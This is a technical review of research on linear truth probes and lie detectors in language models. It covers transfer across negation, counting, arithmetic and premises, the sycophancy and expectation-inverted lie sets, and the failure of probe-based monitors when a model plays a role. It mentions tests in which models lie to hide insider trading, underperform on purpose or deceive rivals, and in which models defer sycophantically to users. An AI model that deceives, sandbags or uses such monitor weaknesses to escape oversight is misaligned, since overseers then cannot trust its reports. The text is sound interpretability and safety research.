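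Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred less well to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TriviaQA, but still did better than chance. The drop on MMLU is probably partly due to the difficulty of the questions, because even probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC than those trained on simple statements. Giving the model a few solved examples first helped, and it helped about as much when some of the solutions were wrong.

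For TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's answers. They sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

### Harmful and safe statements

A variant of CCS uses negation to test a model's values. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". They added "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, trained an ordinary CCS probe on these copies and examined its four scores for each pair. The scores for the safe statement are s(+) and s(−), and those for the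 harmful one are h(+) and h(−).

Their first metric, polar consistency, measures whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other. Its size is

½ · {[s(+) − h(−)]² + [s(−) − h(+)]²},

and it is negative if the "Yes" scores favour one statement while the "No" scores favour the other. The ideal value is just above zero. The second metric, the contradiction index, is

s(+) · h(+) + s(−) · h(−),

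which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are examples that Sadiekh and colleagues give, and the last follows from the formulas.

| Probe's verdict | s(+) | s(−) | h(+) | h(−) | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
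| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have nearly the same values even though their verdicts are opposite, because swapping the safe and harmful statements leaves both formulas unchanged. The metrics can show that a probe treats the two statements as opposites, but not which one it favours. CCS cannot show which one is favoured either, because its sign is arbitrary.

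Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models of 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but at only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. Even at the layers of the larger models that reached this accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of a probe that favours neither label.

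As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32, whereas the index differed by an average of 0.07 between pairs that used "not" and pairs with more varied wording. They take this as evidence that the probes respond to the meaning of the negation. But the control also makes the labels unreliable. For example, "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" is still labelled harmful, although without "not" it reads much more like the safe statement.

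Success on these pairs is weak evidence that CCS found truth. Some of the statements are norms, such as "Men should not show vulnerability", and have no agreed truth value. In the others, the safe statement is usually also kinder, more socially acceptable and what a model trained as an assistant would endorse. CCS could have found any of these features. A test that separates them from truth would need pairs that include unpleasant truths and harmless falsehoods, such as "The plague killed millions of people" and "The plague killed nobody".

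## Counting, arithmetic and changes to the prompt

A statement and its negation depend on the same facts, but other statements take more work to judge. To check "Exactly two of these five cities are in Italy", a model has to recall where each city is and count the Italian ones. Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of statements to find out how much of this work a truth probe can handle. They fitted a supervised linear probe to each set at every layer of four models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

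| Task | A statement of this form | Variation along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Rome is in Italy | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | The city of Rome is not in Peru | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Milan | 3.3% |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Lima, Milan, Cairo | 1.1% |
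| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Oslo, Lima, Milan, Cairo, Quito | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Each set has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. The false equations are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate will not expose most of them. The last column gives the share of all the variation in the activations that lies along the set's own truth direction, measured at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other results are for the same model unless stated otherwise.

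### Early layers reverse negated statements

A probe fitted to single city facts is almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, so its score on those facts gives no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 4. The choice of layer does matter for negated statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the city probe has an AUROC near 0 on them, which means it almost always ranks false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, a probe fitted in the same way to the same facts gets the negations right.

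This change follows the sizes of Bürger and colleagues' two directions, one for truth in general and one that flips with polarity. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explains more and the polarity-dependent direction is weakening. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition in the middle of the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

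The early layers may represent the link between "Paris" and "France" before they process "not". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that wording alone can also produce reversed results. It trained classifiers on the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, and one trained on statements about cities scored 0.35 on their negated versions, where chance is 0.5. On the "smaller than" test, the probe on LLaMA-2's activations had scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark's successful transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations looks stronger in light of these results, because the classifier trained on words alone scored only 0.49 there.

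An early layer cannot explain every failure on negation, however, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read late ones.

### Counting past two

At layer 25, the city probe works well on negated facts, pairs of facts and counts over two cities, but much worse on longer counts. Training a probe on a harder task does not help. A probe trained on counts over two cities has an AUROC of about 1.0 on that task but only 0.57 on counts over five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts.

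The fall in AUROC from 1.0 to 0.57 probably has two causes. If the model often miscounted five cities, no probe could recover the right answer reliably, not even one trained on the task. That could account for the fall from 1.0 to 0.82, but not for the rest, because both probes read the same activations. The probe trained on the task separates true counts from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, and the two-city probe mostly fails to, so the direction that separates true from false must also differ between the two tasks.

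The model can also solve two-city counts without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the named country. Consistent with this, probes can read truth at about the same depth for two-city counts as for pairs of facts, but only at a much greater depth for longer counts. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list one city at a time, the AUROC of probes trained on the task fell mostly when the third city was added, and the fourth and fifth made little further difference.

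The two-city probe might therefore be detecting that all the cities match the country, which doesn't show whether a count over five is right. If so, it was never a truth probe, and its failure is less interesting. But the probe for single facts also fails on the longer counts, and it must be tracking more than a match. At the same layer, it handles negations, in which a true statement names a country that does not match the city.

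Poulis and colleagues note that harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the failures. They add that the probes read only the last token, and that the truth of a count might be stored at other tokens or in a form that no linear probe can read. They also caution that the 0.82 might itself come from a feature specific to counting statements that happens to correlate with truth. They did not check how often the models answer these questions correctly, so the role of the models' ability remains a guess.

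The last column of the table shows that truth accounts for 17% of the variation among city facts but about 1% among longer counts and equations. This suggests a further problem for methods without labels. CCS finds truth only when truth is salient, so it would probably do worse on these tasks than the supervised probes did, although Poulis and colleagues did not test it.

### Arithmetic

Probes for arithmetic fail in a similar way, but a lack of readable information explains more of the failure here. At layer 25, a probe trained on single operations does well on single operations, worse on two and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations stays below 0.65 on three. Under one of the prompts described below, even a probe trained on three operations reaches only 0.59 on new three-operation statements, so any linear probe has little information to use there.

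The model may still have the answer in another form. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and tried to read the first digit of the result from the activations at the equals sign. A linear regression, which has to place the ten digits in order along one line, failed at every layer. A probe that placed them around a circle was right about 92% of the time in the last layers, and so was a classifier with a separate direction for each digit. Linear weights can therefore recover the digit if they use more than one direction. A truth probe has only one, so it depends on the model having already compared the result with the number in the statement.

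Sun and colleagues also trained detectors to predict whether the model's own answer to a sum would be right. Without further training, these detectors were about 85% accurate on the steps of worked word problems, nearly as good as detectors trained on those steps. Every step was a single addition in a fixed format, and the model had written down its earlier results. In "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", by contrast, the model has to hold the 52 in its activations. This difference may explain why the detectors transferred to word problems even though transfer from one operation to two failed. Probes may therefore still work on longer problems if the model solves them one written step at a time.

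### Asking whether the statement is correct

In the experiments so far, the model only read a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then fitted new probes. For single facts, negations and pairs of facts, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones at some layers. For arithmetic and counting, the old and new directions were more alike in the last layers. Other ways of asking for a verdict gave directions close to each other, whether the answer options were "true" and "false" or "yes" and "no".

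Probes fitted on prompts without the question did not transfer reliably to activations from prompts that included it. The arithmetic probes lost some accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply at certain layers for the probes for single and negated facts, and the counting probes did badly throughout.

But the question improved transfer between tasks when it was present in both training and testing. At layer 25, adding it raised the average AUROC of a probe trained on single operations from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three sets of city facts. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the gain was mainly in transfer from counting to city facts. Probes failed to transfer to the longer counts with every prompt.

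The effect needs both a question about whether the statement is correct and the cue "Answer:". Poulis and colleagues tried a meaningless opening, "Green table running bright", and a neutral one, "Read the following sentence", both with "Answer:" at the end. These changed the directions less and left the pattern of transfer about the same. Asking the question without "Answer:" hardly changed the directions.

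This makes the better transfer harder to interpret. At "Answer:", the probe may be detecting the verdict the model is about to give. A direction that separates "yes" from "no" would work for both sums and cities, even if the model represented their truth differently. It might also follow the output when the output is wrong, as Mallen and colleagues' probes sometimes did at late layers. A prompt that asks "Are you able to evaluate" the statement gives a very similar direction, although the literal answer is always "yes". This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but the model may treat the question as a request for a verdict. A better test would use models that answer falsely.

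### When a premise changes the verdict

A prompt can also supply information about the statement. For example, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put the false premise "December is not during the winter for New York" before the statement "In New York, days are shortest in December". They distinguish three reasonable ways to treat such a premise.

| Treatment of the premise | Effect on the verdict |
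|---|---|
| Ignore it | None |
| Assume that it is true | A supporting premise raises the probability and its denial lowers it |
| Judge it independently | The same whether the text affirms or denies the premise |

They tested probes on Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each prompt contained a school science question, some relevant facts as premises, and a proposed answer. Each premise was labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows the average probabilities from a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7b. The probe was trained on prompts without premises, and its average probability on such prompts was 0.50.

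| Premises | Answer that follows from the facts | Answer that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The premises clearly affect the probe's output. Calling them incorrect moves the output back towards 0.50 but not past it, so the output only partly reflects what the text says about them. Schouten and colleagues allow for such a mixture, in which a model leans towards treating the text as true without assuming that it is. In OLMo's instruction-tuned version, the later layers depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise.

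Under any of the three treatments, a probe should not respond to irrelevant text. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of each premise with random ones, the same probe's verdict moved about as far as it had with the real premise. Facts irrelevant to the answer moved it 90% as far. These figures ignore direction, so the random letters may not have pushed the verdict consistently towards either answer. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced both effects to 50–60% of the real premise's effect, which is still large.

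When a premise is relevant to a claim, whether a shift in the probe's output is an error depends on what the probe is for. Schouten and colleagues' second dataset contains claims about pictures, such as "The children are wet". The model is not given the picture, so the claim cannot be checked until a premise describes it, and a probe that ignored the description would be useless. In the New York example, a lower probability is correct if the premise sets up an imaginary world. If a user is simply mistaken about December, the same shift is an error for anyone who wants to know what the model represents as true about New York. Training a probe on isolated facts does not show whether it measures what is true according to the text or what the model represents as true about the world.

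Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13b towards "false" along the probe's direction. Answers that followed from the premises became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that contradicted them became more probable. The model therefore seems to use this direction, at least in part, when it draws a conclusion from what it has read.

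Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe on Gemma 3 27B to "Yes" and "No" answers to basic factual questions. After a short exchange in which the user declared it opposite day, the probe ranked the false answers above the true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the appropriate reply, which is normally also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, still labelling the factual answers as true.

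The new probe's verdicts on general questions stayed the same during two longer conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model claimed spiritual powers and called itself a god. Its verdicts still reversed on questions about the topic of each conversation. CCS usually did worse than chance on these questions too, and it sometimes also failed on the general ones. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the verdict switched back and forth depending on which one was speaking. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect.

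Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its knowledge may not have changed. The argument between two speakers supports this, since a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every turn. The questions about consciousness are a weak test of truth, because whether a model has experiences is disputed. The claims about spiritual powers are a better test. The probe's readings on these claims matched what the character would say, so a monitor meant to catch falsehoods would have missed them.

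Conflict between a text and the model's own knowledge also affects the angle between truth directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models begin a true and a false completion about each statement, and took the difference between the two activations. They compared this difference with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The resulting directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and most alike in middle ones, but never identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. The activations come from just before the model writes, so the differences may partly reflect its plan to support or reject the statement.

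### Directions for correct answers

Azizian and colleagues studied a different kind of truth, whether the model's own answers are correct. They trained probes on three models, using seven datasets of general knowledge, biology, reading and mathematics questions. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, but results from other layers and models were similar. Probes trained on three general-knowledge datasets worked on each other's questions, while biology and mathematics remained separate. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the most similar pair, from two of the general-knowledge datasets, was above 0.7.

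The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for some of these numbers. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a substantial resemblance. Across pairs of datasets, the similarity of two directions had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the probes transferred, so similarity accounted for only about a third of the variance in transfer.

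A low cosine between two probes' directions need not prevent transfer. Suppose every true statement had the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). Probes with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, yet both would classify every statement correctly. A measure weighted by how the activations vary deals with this problem. The plain cosine also cannot explain why a probe may transfer from one dataset to another but not the other way round, since its value is the same in both cases. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe that predicted the outcome of a model's check on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.934 when trained on sentence entailment and tested on trivia, but 0.587 when the two were swapped.

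Azizian and colleagues have stronger evidence than the cosines. A probe trained on six datasets at once did not work well on the seventh, and neither did the best possible combination of the six separate directions. A more flexible classifier, made of 16 small networks, was no better. They also tried stricter thresholds, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen dataset. The strictest method accepted only 9% of wrong answers on average, but it also accepted only 24% of right answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary probe.

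This is good evidence against a universal detector of a model's own mistakes, but much weaker evidence about statements that the model reads. One reason is that the model's activations may represent its wrong answer as true, in which case a probe that read them accurately would be counted as failing.

*Correctness Is a Direction*, from October 2026, comes closer to testing statements because the model reads answers that people wrote. For each of 50 questions, the paper subtracts the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averages the 50 differences to get a single direction. The next table shows the results of using a direction from ARC, a set of school science questions, to choose answers in other sets. The figures are percentage points gained or lost compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

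| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC itself | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology (MMLU) | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry (MMLU) | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history (MMLU) | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| Most natural ending (HellaSwag) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The paper takes the low cosines between its directions as a sign that models have several independent notions of correctness. Its transfer results don't fit this interpretation well. In the Qwen model, the directions for ARC and biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction gained 20 points on biology. It even helped on history, which has little in common with school science.

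The losses on HellaSwag are not evidence of separate kinds of truth, because the task is to find the most natural ending to a text, and an unnatural ending need not be false. The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA's own questions gained between 38 and 45 points on the same three models, far more than the ARC direction did. This could mean that resisting misconceptions involves a separate direction, or that 50 examples were enough to fit a direction to the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers. A classifier given only the wording would help to decide between these explanations.

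The October study makes a shared direction for factual questions somewhat more plausible, but its tests are easy because the model compares several answers to the same question, so no threshold is needed. On single answers to ARC questions, the direction from the Qwen model had an AUROC of only 0.693.

Transfer also seems to depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over guessing the more common label when tested on a new dataset. On average, the probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than guessing, although poorly placed thresholds might partly explain this.

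The October study also tested its ARC direction on answers written by a model. The model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and the study used the direction to pick one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. The paper attributes this result to format, since the model's answers were longer and less regular than those in ARC. The wrong answers were also the model's own mistakes, which could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

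## Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Azizian and colleagues took the failure of probes to transfer between tasks as evidence that each task has its own truth direction. Ying and colleagues dispute this inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that activations contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work on any subject to ones that work on only one dataset, and that a probe fitted to one dataset picks up a mixture of them. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of true and false statement and several kinds of lie.

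### The statements and the lies

| Kind of truth | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": not wrong | The same action: wrong |

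The first four kinds have about 1,200 statements each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true statements, then made false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed poor or ambiguous results by hand and presented each statement as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The 4,000 ethical items come from an older dataset, in which the user describes an action and the model replies that it is or is not wrong. An ethical verdict counts as true if people generally accept it. A fictional statement counts as true if it holds in the story, though other researchers label some statements about invented things as neither true nor false.

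The false statements are negations of true ones, so "not" appears mostly in false statements. A probe could use "not" as a sign of falsehood across the first four kinds of truth, but this would not help with ethics, where "This is not wrong" is correct for some actions and incorrect for others.

The sycophancy set uses multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers asked each question plainly and recorded the model's answer. They then asked it again, adding a short biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the user's own answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the reply counted as a lie. Each lie is paired with an honest reply to the same question and biography, where the user favours the model's original answer and the model repeats it. Llama-3.3-70B switched answers on only 8.5% of the questions, and less often when its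 original answer was correct or confident.

The expectation-inverted set has about 600 true and false statements, each following a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects false statements, the researchers label those as honest and the true ones as lies.

### Transfer between the sets

The probes are logistic regressions on the average activation over the tokens of the reply, at layer 33 of 80.

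| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any set | The same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophancy or expectation-inverted | about 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | about as high as the best single probe |

Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked on some of three older tests in which the model itself lies to reach a goal: hiding insider trading, underperforming on purpose and playing a deceptive role. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 and the type of probe because they gave the best transfer among the five kinds of truth, which favours the good results somewhat. They did not tune either for the two lying sets.

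### When a true statement counts as a lie

A perfect detector of literal truth would get an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted set, because it would rank every true statement above every false one, the opposite of the correct order under that set's labels. A low score there can therefore mean that a truth probe is working. As in Jayabahu's game, swapping the two labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the published results are easy to reinterpret.

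On the expectation-inverted set, the probes fitted on the five kinds have an AUROC of about 0.45 when scored against literal truth and 0.55 when scored against what the user expects. Both are close to chance, so the probes track neither, though they could contain some of both, with the two cancelling out. These figures also summarise several probes, which may differ.

Relabelling changes the result for transfer in the other direction. If the true statements in the expectation-inverted set had been labelled true during training, the probe would have had the same weights with the opposite sign, and its AUROC on the five kinds would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.28. A probe for literal truth trained only on statements made under a dishonest prompt would thus work moderately well on ordinary statements. The 0.28, which Ying and colleagues describe as a failure to generalise, is better evidence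 of a shared truth direction than the 0.60 from the sycophancy set.

The labels also affect what the joint probe detects. It scores well on every set, so it must rank true statements above false ones after an ordinary prompt and reverse that order after the dishonest one, which no probe for literal truth can do. The joint probe is closer to a detector of replies that suit the prompt, so calling it a general truth direction uses the word "truth" loosely.

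Ying and colleagues cite *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that probes follow the answer a model has been told to give. Long and colleagues asked models to judge statements under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions. But each instruction had its own separately trained probe, and under the deceptive instruction the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe that predicts it produces a truth probe. Long and colleagues themselves conclude that the factual information survives and that later layers change the output, although they say that their probes cannot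 prove this.

### When a model gives in to an expert

The sycophancy result is harder to attribute to the labels. In one version of the set, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had initially answered correctly. Every sycophantic answer is then false and every honest one true, so a probe for literal truth should do well, but the probes for the other kinds of truth still failed.

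One possible reason is that the professor's opinion changed what the model represents as true. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, and a model that accepts it is not lying. Keeping only questions on which the model had been confident gave similar results, but this does not rule out the explanation, since confident people also defer to experts. Another possible reason is that the questions are much harder than "A triangle has three sides", and Poulis and colleagues found that difficulty alone can make transfer fail. Finally, in a typical reply, "I believe the best answer is (D)", most of the tokens come before the letter, so averaging over all the tokens may dilute whatever the model represents about the answer's truth.

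A probe trained on the sycophancy set may also fail to transfer to the other kinds, because the model agrees with the user in both members of every pair. The label therefore matches a simpler feature, whether the user's answer differs from the one the model would have given. As with Alice's opinion in the DeepMind experiments, a probe could learn to compare the two answers without representing whether either is true. A plain statement about triangles contains no user's answer, so such a probe would have nothing to compare.

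### A cosine weighted by the data

Low cosines between truth directions were part of the case against a general direction. Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with one that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary:

weighted cosine = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and take two probes with weights w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0. In the weighted version, the numerator is 100 · 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 · (−1) = 99. Each square root is √(100 + 1), so the denominator is 101 and the weighted cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98.

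The two probes differ only in how they weight the second number, which barely varies. For an activation of (10, 1) their scores are 11 and 9, and for (−10, 1) they are −9 and −11. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The weighting matters for language models because their activations vary along relatively few directions. Each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 dimensions account for most of the variation in their data.

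Across all pairs of sets, the weighted cosine between a probe and the test set's own probe accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), reported an R² of at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine for three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including ones on gender classification and film reviews. The ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06.

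They also showed mathematically why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each group. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the test set also has equal numbers of true and false statements, and its own probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities level off at nearly the same rate as s grows.

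| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine | 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Given the proof, the R² of 0.98 is a less surprising finding about truth. The test set's own probe is nearly perfect, so its scores closely match the labels, and a probe that correlates with it must also match them. The method needs labelled test data to fit that probe, and anyone with such data can measure the AUROC directly. The method is also less accurate with other reference probes, with R² dropping to 0.79 for a difference-in-means reference. It is mainly useful for comparing directions.

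### What failed transfer leaves open

If a probe fitted on facts fails on sycophancy, its direction does not work for both, but another direction might. A probe uses whatever features fit its training labels, including ones that are misleading on other data. Negation is the clearest precedent. Probes trained only on affirmative statements often gave reversed results on negated ones, yet Bürger and colleagues found a direction that worked on both.

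Ying and colleagues therefore treat the joint probe's success as the important result. At least one direction separates the labels in every set, and probes fitted to single sets do not find it.

The same gap affects an argument against universal lie detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish an honest from a dishonest system prompt placed before the same factual statement. They tried dozens of prompt pairs, many aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the test results. They recommend matching probes to specific threats instead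 of looking for a universal detector. This may be good advice for a monitor built today, but each probe learned from only one pair of prompts, so the uneven results do not show that a probe trained on many pairs would fail.

### Erasing directions

To find directions at both ends of their spectrum, Ying and colleagues first fitted a probe to all the sets together, removed its direction from every activation, and fitted another probe to what remained. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions that each worked across the sets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of sets and fitted new probes to one set at a time. Each of these probes was accurate on its own set and near chance on most others.

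Five general directions do not imply five general concepts, for the same reason that twenty perpendicular CCS probes did not imply twenty notions of truth. The specific directions may not represent types of truth either, because once the shared information is removed, a new probe can only use what is peculiar to its dataset, and that might just be a habit of wording.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes just enough from the activations to stop any linear probe from predicting a given label. After Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds were still almost perfect on their own sets. This is unsurprising, because LEACE removes only one dimension for a yes-or-no label. But the probes now transferred to some sets and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased. A single truth direction shared equally by every set would not produce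 these selective failures.

Ying and colleagues also fitted these results with a simple model in which each direction belongs to some group of sets. The model assigned most of the weight to directions shared by three to six sets. It penalises the total number of directions, counting a shared one only once. This biases it towards shared directions over separate ones, but not towards groups of three to six over a single direction shared by all sets.

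### Steering with the general direction

The joint probe's success suggests that a probe can use a general direction to read truth from the activations, but the evidence is against the model itself using that direction. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probabilities of the correct answer and of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

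| Direction | Average change in log(P(correct)/P(wrong)) | Change for the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one set | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

The specific directions mostly helped, by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong one more. All the effects were small. A change of +0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The effects were smallest where the model had favoured the wrong answer, so steering strengthened correct answers instead of correcting errors.

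Part of the explanation may be that the test contains only factual questions. The general direction also has to fit the sycophancy set, and the direction specific to that set did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that the model uses only the specific ones. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for changing behaviour.

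Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in the ally-and-rival game, using a model instructed to deceive rivals. On trials where the secret bit was 1, when the activations were pushed along a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52%. A probe fitted on ally trials alone was worse at reading the truth, but pushing along it moved the share between 16% and 93%. The push was the same on every trial, so it may have made the model favour one answer whether or not it was true.

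### Before and after training as an assistant

Probes fitted to the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy set in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which have not had post-training (training as assistants). In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the activations for sycophantic answers away from those for other falsehoods, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

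The decline is fairly consistent, but in two Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers limited the size of the probe's weights more strictly. The proposed link to behaviour is speculative, since no experiment changed the geometry to see whether sycophancy changed too. Post-training might also make models more willing to accept a user's answer as true, which would lower the AUROC without changing how they represent lies.

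### One concept or a sum of many

A joint probe can succeed even if the model has no common representation of truth. One example has two sets of statements and activations of two numbers each.

| | First set, true | First set, false | Second set, true | Second set, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Description 2 | (0, 1.4) | (0, −1.4) | (1.4, 0) | (−1.4, 0) |

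In the first description, a probe fitted to the first set has the direction (1, 1) and gives every statement in the second set a score of 0. A joint probe has the direction (1, 0) and classifies every statement in both sets correctly. The model appears to have one general truth feature, the first number, and another feature that flips between the sets. In the second description, each set has its own truth feature, and the joint probe adds them, with the direction (1, 1). But the second row contains the same points as the first, turned by 45 degrees. Linear probes give the same results on both, so we cannot tell from a joint probe's success which description is right.

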